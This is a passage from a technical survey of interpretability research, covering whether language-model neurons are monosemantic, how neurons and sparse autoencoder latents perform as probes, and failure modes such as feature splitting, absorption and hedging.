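For several years, most researchers considered neurons too polysemantic to study directly. In 2023, Anthropic researchers examined a small one-layer model, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on their interpretability scale. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that this view was mistaken and that networks are "already clean". Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, often with related offshoots, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% had no clear explanation. Cammarata found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

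Some of the older evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained new versions of about the same size on the same data, with architectural improvements that researchers had developed for other reasons. In these versions, 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. This is the strongest part of the argument, because nearly all the apparent polysemanticity disappeared even though the network had no more room for features. The result does not settle the question for language models, which have to represent far more rare facts and phrases.

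Two more studies followed in November. The table compares what each of the three counts as evidence.

| Study | Model | Basis for judging a neuron | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | A reader's judgement of the job of each pole | About 90% of poles have one main job |
| Tigges and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | The circuits it takes part in | Most neurons have one mode or one that dominates |
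| Shone and Dunlap | Llama 3.1 8B, among others | The concepts it adds to the output | Two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer |

Tigges and colleagues also tested whether written descriptions of neurons are precise enough to replace the neurons. They removed a neuron and put back activations that a language model had predicted from the neuron's description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. AI agents also used the descriptions to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which shows that the descriptions capture real triggers. But writing texts to fit a description does not test for other triggers, so this result is weaker evidence that a neuron has no second meaning.

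The 90% figure depends on what counts as a single thing and on the threshold for weak activations, which Cammarata says mostly add related offshoots. In some small samples of strong activations, the share that were not arbitrary mixtures was closer to 97%, but this looser standard also accepts neurons that respond to several related things. Counting poles separately also means that a neuron whose positive and negative poles respond to unrelated things counts as two clean poles. This way of counting is reasonable for a probe that uses one neuron with a positive weight, because only the positive pole can trigger the probe. But a probe on many neurons can give some of them negative weights, so their negative poles can trigger it too.

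### Replies about model size and data

Two replies on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, questioned how far these results generalise. inneratom-ai examined the finding by Tigges and colleagues that removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raises its loss by only 2.9%. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts, and leaves the rest idle. One shared expert is always on, and the original test removed none of its activations. When the shared expert is included and all neurons are ranked together, the model needs about 12% of its active neurons to keep the rise in loss within the same limit, compared with 7.8% in the original test.

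The reply covered 23 open models. All four families without experts showed the trend that the previous section described for Gemma 3: a smaller share of neurons but a larger number as models grow. The last column of the table shows the average growth in this number each time a model's size doubles.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
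| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 1.6 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 1.5 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 1.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.2 times |

These numbers are consistent with the claim that most neurons have one function, since 286,000 neurons could each have a clear meaning. But they make it less practical to explain a prediction neuron by neuron. If 3% of the neurons needed in the largest Gemma 3 model had no clear explanation, about 8,600 neurons would be unexplained on every token.

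inneratom-ai also found that the router can make neurons look cleaner than they are. Neurons in experts seemed unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. A neuron that receives only legal text has few chances to respond to anything else. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, so the effect may be weaker there.

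In the other reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the work but asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used, because an explanation is most useful if it still holds in new situations. The post proposes tests on gibberish, patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself, system prompts, jailbreaks, and glitch tokens, which are tokens that make a model behave oddly.

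The change in the top examples of 70M.L1.N111 and the different meanings of BERT's neuron 221 support this concern. A 90% figure from ordinary text could fall considerably on jailbreaks, which are among the inputs a safety probe most needs to handle. Nobody has yet published the proposed tests, so the size of any drop is unknown.

### Why a clean output does not prevent false positives

The newer studies partly redefine the question. Tigges and colleagues look first at what the neuron does, and only second at how similar the activating texts are. Shone and Dunlap judge a neuron by its output, so the "John" neuron is clean by their standard because it adds the same name in both cases.

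A probe, however, uses only the activation. If a researcher used the "John" neuron to detect text about the Gospel, text about password cracking would cause false positives. If 400 of 1,000 firings were on text about the Gospel, 350 on text about other people called John and 250 on text about the password-cracking tool, the probe's precision would be 0.4, even though the neuron's output always means the same thing.

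The 1% figure has a similar limit because it refers to concepts that a neuron contributes at the same time. A neuron with ten unrelated, equally common triggers that never occur together would never contribute two concepts at once, but a probe that used it to detect one of the ten would have a precision of only 0.1.

Counting modes by their causal effect can also hide false positives. If one mode accounts for 70% of a neuron's firings and nearly all of its effect on the model's predictions, the neuron has one dominant role by this measure, but the other 30% of firings still trigger the probe. A higher threshold helps if those firings are weaker, but not if they are equally strong and only have less effect on the rest of the network.

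So both sides of the dispute can be right about the same neuron. A neuron with one consistent role can be useful for explaining how a model reaches a prediction, but using it to detect a feature requires knowing everything that makes it fire, which the tests on activating texts measure.

### Neurons as detectors without training

Shone and Dunlap tested how well neurons detect harmful text when a researcher picks them by meaning instead of training a probe. For each neuron, they had the passages that activate it most, an automatically generated description and the words that the J-lens associates with its output. An AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude or a simple similarity search used this information to choose neurons for a given kind of harm. The method needs no labelled examples.

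As mentioned in the previous section, these neurons generally beat keyword and similarity searches, which shows that they carry information that the wording alone doesn't give. They usually do worse than trained classifiers, as one would expect if their other triggers cause false positives. A trained classifier can reduce these false positives by adding up neurons that share the target but few other triggers, as the sum of three neurons did for "social security". It can also give negative weights to neurons that respond to harmless lookalikes.

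Shone and Dunlap also steered the model with the same neurons by adding a neuron's output direction, w_out, to the residual stream. This worked about as well as using directions from trained methods, although the neurons usually did not match those methods at detection. Steering uses only w_out, so the unrelated inputs that make a neuron fire cannot interfere with it, which may explain the difference.

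Using a neuron directly, without training a probe, is most useful when there are few or no labelled examples, such as for a new kind of misuse. A researcher can pick a neuron that seems relevant, run it on ordinary text, label what it fires on, and then use the false positives as hard negatives when training a probe. This procedure finds only examples that activate the chosen neuron, so the researcher also has to look elsewhere for cases it misses.

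## Probing with sparse autoencoder latents instead of neurons

A probe on a single neuron gives false positives when the neuron also responds to something else, and a probe that combines many neurons is hard to interpret. Since 2023, many researchers have therefore probed the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead. A latent is a unit of an SAE that represents one of its learned directions. If every latent matched one feature, a probe could use a single latent, and its errors would show how the researcher's label differs from the network's feature. But SAEs also make errors, and some of these look exactly like a difference between the label and the feature.

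### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns the activations x of one token into a list of latents z, and a decoder, which turns the latents back into an approximation x̂ of the activations:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The list z is much longer than x. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one with 25,000 latents on a small model that has 768 numbers per token. The function σ is a ReLU or a variant that also removes small positive values, so most latents are zero on any given token. Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Training needs no labels and minimises the average of

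‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the latents)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second discourages activating many latents at once. Some SAEs instead penalise the number of active latents or keep only the largest activations. The average number of active latents per token is called L0.

This design follows from the additive model in the first section, in which activations are a sum of a few feature directions. An SAE with one latent for each feature could reconstruct such activations with very few active latents. It would undo superposition, and also a rotation, because its directions don't depend on the neuron axes. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. The encoder direction corresponds to the probe vector in the work of Garg and colleagues, and the decoder direction corresponds to their representation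 vector.

### How well latents separate concepts

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured how differently a unit responds to the classes of a dataset, such as the four news categories of AG News. For each unit, they estimated the distribution of its activations on each of the k classes. If M is the average of these distributions and H is entropy, the unit's score is

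D = √((H(M) − average of H over the classes) / log₂ k)

This is 0 if the unit responds identically to all classes and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. The table gives the average over all units for Google's Gemma 2 2B.

| Dataset | Model's own units | SAE with 16,000 latents | SAE with 65,000 latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News categories | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
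| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Types of name | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

The latents are clearly better, but the comparison overstates their advantage in two ways. First, it compares them with coordinates of a layer's output, as in the BERT study, rather than with MLP neurons. Second, any unit that fires on only one class scores 1 by definition, and a rarely active latent can do this by chance. With four equally common classes, a latent that fires on just three random texts has a 1 in 16 chance of scoring 1.

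Some latents also remain polysemantic. Fereidouni and colleagues took the 80 units with the highest average activation for each of four parts of speech. Among the model's own units, about 38% of those in any of the four sets were in all four, compared with 18% for the smaller SAE.

Good scores also don't show that an SAE has found the network's features. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and others in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. A researcher needs this kind of control, like the random directions in BERT, before treating an interpretable latent as a discovery about the network.

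### Splitting

A wide SAE may divide one feature among several narrower latents, an effect called feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an example in Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma 2 models. One latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L".

Each half of a split has high precision and low recall for the original feature, so a k-sparse probe improves when it can use both. If 850 of 1,000 tokens that start with the letter have it in lowercase, the lowercase latent alone has precision 1, recall 0.85 and F1 0.92, while the two latents together have an F1 of 1. Chanin and colleagues count a split whenever one more latent raises F1 by over 0.03. This rule misses lopsided splits. If 950 of the 1,000 tokens were lowercase, the second latent would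 add only 0.026.

The curve of F1 against k therefore looks the same whether the SAE has split one feature into several latents or the concept is a union of features in the network. A researcher can train SAEs of different widths to distinguish these cases. Bussmann and colleagues cite work by Leask and others that compared an SAE with one twice its size. Only a third of the latents in the larger SAE represented new concepts, and the rest mostly divided up what the smaller SAE already represented. The number of latents for a concept thus depends partly on the width the researcher chooses.

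Decoder directions can also help show whether a group of latents comes from splitting a general feature or is a plain union of separate features. If the general feature has direction v and each specific one adds its own direction rᵢ, at right angles to v and to the others, the split latents have decoder directions v + rᵢ. They all share the general feature's direction v, and if v and every rᵢ have equal length, any two of them have a cosine of ½. The members of a plain union, such as separate features for three sports, could have directions at right angles to each other.

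SAEs can also learn conjunctions that are not features of the network. Six latents can represent every combination of three colours and three shapes, but two have to fire each time. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one has to fire. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine, even if the network represents colour and shape separately. This makes a latent for "red triangle" weak evidence that the network has such a feature, and a probe for "red" that uses this latent alone will miss the other red shapes.

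### Absorption in a two-feature example

Feature splitting at least divides a concept along recognisable lines, whereas in feature absorption a general latent remains but stops firing on a few specific cases that have their own latents. Chanin and colleagues proved that the sparsity penalty encourages absorption whenever one feature always occurs with another.

Let w₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and w₂ the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. "Short" never occurs without "starts with S". Consider an SAE with two latents and an adjustable degree of absorption δ, between 0 and 1:

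| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latent 1 | w₁ − δw₂ | w₁ |
| Latent 2 | w₂ | w₂ + δw₁ |

With δ = 0, each latent represents one feature. The next table shows what happens on two words for any δ.

| Word | Activations | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Reconstruction | Sum of latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "sun" | w₁ | 1 | 0 | w₁ | 1 |
| "short" | w₁ + w₂ | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)w₁ + w₂ + δw₁ = w₁ + w₂ | 2 − δ |

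The reconstruction is exact whatever δ is, because latent 2 adds back the part of w₁ that latent 1 leaves out. If p₁ is the share of tokens that start with S but are not "short", and p₂ is the share that are "short", the average sum of the latents is

p₁ + p₂(2 − δ)

This falls steadily as δ rises, so training pushes δ towards 1, where the "starts with S" latent is zero on "short". The argument also works for SAEs that fix the length of decoder directions at 1. Latent 2 then has the value √(1 + δ²), and the sum on "short" falls from 2 at δ = 0 to about 1.41 at δ = 1.

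Real features are less regular, and Chanin and colleagues found that absorption can then be partial. When the strength of the general feature varied in their toy model, its latent still fired alongside the specific one, but at only 0.22 instead of 1. When the general feature was a quarter weaker than usual, the latent did not fire at all. A weaker form of absorption also appeared when the specific feature occurred with the general one only 95% of the time. With partial absorption, recall depends heavily on the threshold.

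### The latent that misses "short"

The names in the example come from a real SAE. Chanin and colleagues chose first letters as a test because the correct label is always clear. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the residual stream at that word. They trained a linear probe on these activations to serve as the reference. For each letter, they took the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe.

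In layer 3, latent 6510 detects words that start with S with an F1 of 0.81, which would mean a recall of 0.68 if its precision were perfect. It fires on most of these words but not on "short", which the probe classifies correctly and the model can spell. Latent 1085 fires on "short" instead, and on little else apart from variants such as "SHORT".

Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction. When the researchers set it to zero, the model's score for S relative to other letters dropped much more than when they set any other latent to zero. The effect disappeared when they repeated the test after removing the probe's direction from latent 1085. The model's ability to identify S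 as the first letter of "short" therefore depended on the part of latent 1085 that lies along the probe's direction.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and their own SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The first-letter latents did not match the linear probe in any of the Gemma Scope SAEs. Latents from SAEs with a low L0 tended to have high precision and low recall, while latents from SAEs with a high L0 tended to have the reverse.

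The absorption rate is the number of absorbed cases divided by the number of cases the linear probe gets right. A case counts as absorbed only if none of the general latents fire and one specific latent has a much larger causal effect than any other. The rate therefore excludes partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb the feature together. It also cannot be measured after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has already copied the first letter to a later token.

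### Absorption or a narrower feature

Absorption produces high precision and low recall, which usually indicate that a feature is narrower than the label. When probing with latents, a researcher has to rule out absorption before drawing that conclusion.

Suppose a latent fires on 700 of 1,000 tokens that start with the letter S and on nothing else. If the other 300 are all capitalised, the latent probably represents an initial lowercase s. If they are instead every occurrence of a dozen common words, such as "short", "said" and "so", absorption is more likely. The table lists what else to check.

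| Check | Narrower feature | Absorption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed cases | Share a property | Individual words with little in common |
| Latents that fire on missed cases | None for the labelled property, or one for another broad category | A specific latent for each word |
| General latent's encoder direction | Unrelated to particular words | Points away from the absorbed words |
| Decoder directions of the specific latents | No part along the general feature | A part along the general feature |
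| Same concept in a narrower SAE | Recall stays low | Recall rises |

Bussmann and colleagues give an example of the last check. In an SAE with 300 latents on a model trained on children's stories, one latent fires on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent does not fire on "Lily" and "Sue", which have their own latents. Both SAEs are trained on the same model, so the gaps come from the SAE. But a narrower SAE may also merge two separate features, so rising recall alone is not conclusive.

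The causal test on latent 1085 is stronger, but it is also limited. It shows that a specific latent carries the general information, but not that the network has a general feature. The first section's code for coloured shapes has no feature for red, yet a linear probe for "red" overlaps with the direction of every red shape. If later layers also read "red" along the probe's direction, removing that direction from the "red circle" latent would abolish the latent's effect on "red", just as happened for "short". For S, latent 6510 is better evidence of a general feature because it fires on many different words that start with S.

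Since September 2026, "absorption" has also had a nearly opposite meaning. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use it for cases where a general latent replaces the specific ones, such as one latent for "fruit" instead of latents for "apple", "banana" and "pear". In their model, k specific features are active together. Each consists of the shared direction v plus its own part of length α. Using k specific latents costs λk in sparsity penalty, with λ charged for each active latent. Using only the general latent costs λ, plus an error of α²k. The general latent is therefore cheaper when

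λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1)

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two active features and about 0.31 for five. For a single active feature, the general latent is never the better choice, because both options use one latent and only the specific one is exact. The theory therefore matters most when several members of a family are active at once. This is unusual for words, because a token is rarely both "apple" and "pear".

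Zhang and colleagues tested the prediction on families of nouns in SAEs for a small Pythia model. The decoder directions leaned less toward the general direction where the theory predicted a higher threshold. The partial correlations were −0.61 and −0.91 in two layers, for families they had not used to develop the measure. They had first registered a different measure, but it depended mostly on family size. If a general latent replaces the specific ones, a probe for "apple" has high recall and low precision, whereas absorption in the older sense produces low recall and high precision.

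### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

A narrower SAE reduces absorption, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features together.

Take an SAE with a single latent and two features at right angles. Feature 1 is present on 25% of tokens, and feature 2 is present on a fifth of those and nowhere else. A latent that represents only feature 1 leaves feature 2 out of the reconstruction completely. Adding a little of w₂ to the latent makes the reconstruction slightly wrong when feature 1 is alone and much better when both are present. If the encoder and decoder share one direction w₁ + cw₂, scaled to length 1, the lowest error is at

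c = √5 − 2 ≈ 0.24

The trained SAE had almost exactly this mixture, with about a quarter as much of feature 2 as of feature 1. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because feature 2 never occurs alone, so including it never makes the latent fire more often. If the features tend not to occur together, the latent includes a negative amount of feature 2.

Hedging resembles the tilt of a probe trained on a biased dataset, except that the bias comes from ordinary text and the researcher cannot correct it by choosing better negative examples. If feature 2 also occurs alone, the mixed latent responds weakly to it. At a low threshold, these responses are false positives and lower precision. A higher threshold may remove them, as in the example with two directions at an angle.

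To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to an existing SAE and continued training. If an old latent had mixed in part of a feature that now has its own latent, its decoder direction should move away from the new latent's direction. They compared this shift with the shift along random directions and, as a control, continued training a copy without the added latents. Hedging was strongest in SAEs with about 4,000 latents or fewer, but their widest SAE, with 65,536, also had some. In one SAE, a new latent for style sheets in web pages mainly changed an old latent for "rel", the HTML attribute used in links to them.

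| Error | When it occurs | Effect of a wider SAE | Sign in a probing result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Splitting | The SAE has room for finer categories | Worse | Low recall for each latent, and F1 jumps as k grows |
| Absorption | A specific feature always or nearly always comes with a general one | Worse | High precision, with specific cases missing |
| Hedging | Correlated features have too few latents | Better | Responses to a correlated feature, which can lower precision |

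Absorption and hedging also affect the SAE's weights differently. Absorption subtracts the specific feature from the general latent's encoder direction but not from its decoder direction. Hedging changes both directions in the same way.

### Matryoshka autoencoders

Widening an SAE reduces one problem but worsens the others, so Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes nested inside one another. In this design, called a Matryoshka SAE, the first group of latents must reconstruct the activations on its own, and so must each successively larger group that contains it, up to the full set. The training loss is the sum of the losses at all sizes.

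The two-feature example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the inner SAE has only the "starts with S" latent, with the same encoder and decoder as before. On "short", the full SAE still reconstructs the activations exactly, but the inner one produces only (1 − δ)w₁ and has an error of 1 + δ². Adding the sparsity penalties at both levels gives

1 + δ² + λ(3 − 2δ)

which is lowest at δ = λ. With λ = 0.1, the general latent therefore has a value of 0.9 on "short", compared with 0 in an ordinary SAE.

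Bussmann and colleagues trained an SAE on Gemma 2 2B with five nested dictionaries, ranging from 2,048 to 65,536 latents. They compared it on the first-letter task with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the largest latent activations across a batch of tokens.

| Measure, with 40 active latents per token | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
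| Variance explained by the reconstruction | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer. The drop in absorption is large for such a small loss in reconstruction, but first letters are only one kind of feature.

The inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE are narrow SAEs, so they are prone to hedging, which adds specific features to a general latent. Absorption subtracts them, and Chanin and colleagues found that giving the inner levels less weight can balance the two errors. In a toy model with one general and three specific features, an inner weight of 0.25 gave an almost perfect result. In Gemma 2 2B, weights that shrank by a quarter at each step inwards improved several measures, including sparse probing. But a single weight cannot balance every pair of features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee the same latents in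 every training run, and looks for ways to make them more stable.

### Curved features

All these methods assume that a feature is a single direction. Chanin and colleagues cite work by Joshua Engels and others showing that some features of language models are not. Prieto and colleagues found an example in small networks, where the months form a circle. A sparse autoencoder needs several latents to represent a circle. Four latents, for the positive and negative halves of two axes, can reconstruct any point on it, but two of them usually have to be active together. With twelve evenly spaced latents, a single active latent captures about 98% of the squared length on average, and this share rises as latents are added.

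A probe for "autumn" would then need several latents, just as it would if the SAE had split a feature or the network had a union. The number depends on how finely the SAE divides the circle. Comparing decoder directions can reveal the circular arrangement, because each latent is closest to its two neighbours and opposite to others. Latents that share a general feature, as in the splitting example, all have similar pairwise cosines.

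### Comparing latents with ordinary probes

Latents might still make better probes despite their errors. A probe on a few interpretable latents has less room to overfit than one on thousands of raw activations, and an SAE's nonlinearity can suppress some interference that a linear probe cannot. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. The tasks included identifying politicians, front-page headlines, spam, ungrammatical sentences, programming languages and the compound words used by Gurnee and colleagues.

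The main experiments used Gemma 2 9B and SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents. The researchers took the activations at the last token of each text, selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the classes, and trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on them. For comparison, they trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations, from ordinary logistic regression to small neural networks.

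Kantamneni and colleagues imitated a researcher who has to choose a probing method before seeing the test results. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its AUROC on the test set. They did this once with only the baselines available and once with the SAE probes added, and called the procedure a "quiver of arrows". Comparing the best of many SAE probes with the best baseline on the test set would have favoured whichever side had more attempts.

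| Condition | What varied | Effect of SAE probes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Up to 1,024 training examples, balanced classes | Slightly lower average score |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positives | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half the training labels flipped | No average gain |
| Shifted data | Eight test sets with changes such as translation or altered names | Often worse than logistic regression |

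In the standard condition, the procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets. In harder conditions, it selected one for up to 40, so a failure to choose any SAE probes does not explain the lack of a gain. For noisy labels and shifted data, validation scores are unreliable, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. Tests on Llama 3.1 8B with standard, scarce, imbalanced and noisy data gave the same overall result.

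The class imbalance result does not support the hope that latents would be especially useful when positives are few. It is weak evidence about very rare features, though, because the smallest share of positives was 5% and AUROC does not measure precision.

A latent for "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it fired most on the English phrase and not at all on the French one. The original dataset was entirely in English, so it could not have shown that the latent was narrower than its label. The checks above can test whether the network has a narrow English feature or the SAE absorbed the French cases.

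Kantamneni and colleagues also examined why earlier work at Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAE probes. That work took each latent's maximum over all tokens of a text. When they did the same but ordinary probes still used only the last token, SAE probes outperformed them on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. The figure fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also combine information from several tokens, using learned weights like those in an attention block. More than half of the apparent advantage had come from giving only the SAE probes access to the whole text.

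Part of the explanation may be that SAEs lose information. The SAEs of Bussmann and colleagues left 28% to 30% of the variance unexplained, and a feature in that remainder may have no latent. Kantamneni and colleagues also note that even a perfect list of the network's features might give a probe only a small advantage.

### AxBench and the labels of latents

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests many more concepts and shows how much the results depend on picking the right latent. Its concepts come from automatic descriptions of SAE latents, with 500 for each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models. A language model wrote texts for each concept, including 144 training examples. The test sets also contained hard negatives, which used a related word in a different sense, such as "bank" in a text about a river when the concept is a financial bank.

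| Method | Average AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Difference of means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Classifier on word counts | 0.914 |
| Latent chosen by its description | 0.695 |

Choosing the latent with labelled examples instead of by its automatic description closes about nine tenths of the gap with the linear probe. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap at least partly to the descriptions, which tend to name particular words and miss more abstract concepts. A classifier that only counts words does about as well on this dataset as the best latent, so much of the task requires no understanding of the text.

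Wu and colleagues repeated the test with 3,600 extra negative examples per concept, so that only about 1% were positive, and measured F1. The ranking of the methods hardly changed, and SAE latents still did poorly.

Jørgensen and Hansen responded by labelling latents with data instead of automatic descriptions. They ran Gemma 2 on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and matched latents with the tags that users had given the posts. Because F1 depends on the base rate, they calculated what it would be if every tag had the same base rate π₀. With π as the tag's real base rate, this is

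F1 = 2TP / (2TP + c × FP + FN), where c = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

Suppose a tag applies to 100 of 1,000 posts, and a latent finds 90 of them with 9 false positives. Its ordinary F1 is 0.90. At the base rate Jørgensen and Hansen settled on, one in a thousand, c is 111 and F1 falls to 0.15. The adjustment strongly favours latents with few false positives, and could also favour those with gaps from absorption. With labels chosen this way, the latents steered the model's output much better than in AxBench, but the study did not repeat the detection test.

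### Finding features that nobody has labelled

Researchers can train a supervised probe only for a concept they have already thought of, whereas an SAE learns its latents before anyone chooses a label. Wu and colleagues accept that this is an advantage of SAEs. The datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues show what researchers can discover by reading the latents that best separate two classes.

One dataset contained texts by people and by ChatGPT. A single latent distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The researchers then noticed that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. Another dataset labelled sentences as grammatical or not. The output of a latent that seemed to detect bad grammar often differed from these labels, and many of the sentences where it differed were indeed ungrammatical, such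 as "An example of these substances be tobacco." A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of a sample of the labels.

This latent did better than logistic regression on the sentences where the vote and the labels disagreed. The SAE was trained without the wrong labels, which may have protected the latent, although the researchers did use those labels to select it. But ordinary probes could also reveal both problems. Logistic regression gave high scores to many of the same mislabelled sentences, and on general web text, the probe for AI writing responded most to punctuation.

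An ordinary probe combines all its clues into one direction, while latents separate at least some of them. In several datasets, the best latent responded to something unrelated to the label, such as the length of the text or strings of numbers. A researcher can look for such clues before training a probe and remove them from the data. The latents' automatic descriptions need checking, however. The best latent for places in Italy had an AUROC of 0.99 but was described as detecting "names of researchers and scientific authors".

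If a latent suggests a new feature, the researcher still has to define the label independently of when the latent fires. Otherwise, the label will exclude the cases the latent misses. For example, if a latent fires on female names but not on "Lily", the label should include "Lily". An ordinary probe trained with that label can then find the cases the latent misses.

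## Checking by intervention which feature the model uses

Probes, neurons and latents can all show that a layer carries information about a feature, but not that the rest of the network uses it. If "politician" and "political" are both readable from the same layer, the model's next word could depend on either, both or neither. To find out, a researcher has to change the activations and see how the output changes.

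### Readable information that a network does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, probed networks for a property they knew was useless for the networks' task. The networks learned to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first one, contradicts it or does neither. For one version of the training data, they kept only the roughly 70,000 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then trained a probe on the finished network to distinguish past from present tense in other sentences. For comparison, they trained a network on equally many ordinary pairs. They repeated the experiment with singular and plural subjects and objects.

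The table gives the probe's accuracy in percent for one type of recurrent network. Chance is 50%. The networks started either from word vectors pretrained on other text or from random ones.

| Property | Pretrained vectors, property varies | Pretrained vectors, property constant | Random vectors, property varies | Random vectors, property constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
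| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Holding a property constant made almost no difference. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors, but accuracy stayed above chance without them.

The same effect occurred with pure noise in an artificial task. Networks had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" into a random half of the strings. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less well in networks with fewer hidden units. Spare capacity therefore seems to let networks retain information that is useless for the task.

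These networks are much smaller than current language models, but *Amnesic Probing* (2021) reached a similar conclusion for BERT. It removed properties from the model's representations and found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how important that property was for the task. A model trained on all kinds of text probably uses most of the properties a probe can detect on some of that text, so it is more useful to test whether a property affects the behaviour under study.

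Probe accuracy is also a poor guide to which layer matters. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes a direction in Chameleon-7B, a model for text and images, that a probe could read throughout layers 0 to 15. Changing the activations along that direction had by far the clearest effect at layer 5.

### How overlap affects an intervention

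An intervention changes the activations at one layer, runs the remaining layers as usual, and compares the output with that of an unchanged run. According to Shi and colleagues, an intervention can support a stronger claim than a probe can, provided that the behaviour changes through the claimed pathway. The table lists three common interventions, where h is the residual stream and v is a direction of length 1.

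| Intervention | What the researcher does | Change in the residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ablating a neuron | Sets its activation a to r, which is zero or its average | (r − a)w_out |
| Removing a direction | Subtracts the part of h along v | −(v·h)v |
| Steering | Adds v with a strength of α | αv |

If a later layer reads another feature along a direction u, intervening changes that reading, u·h, by (r − a)(u·w_out), −(v·h)(u·v) or α(u·v), depending on the intervention. The reading stays the same only if u is at right angles to the change in h or that change is zero. Intervening on one feature therefore also alters the readings of features that overlap with it.

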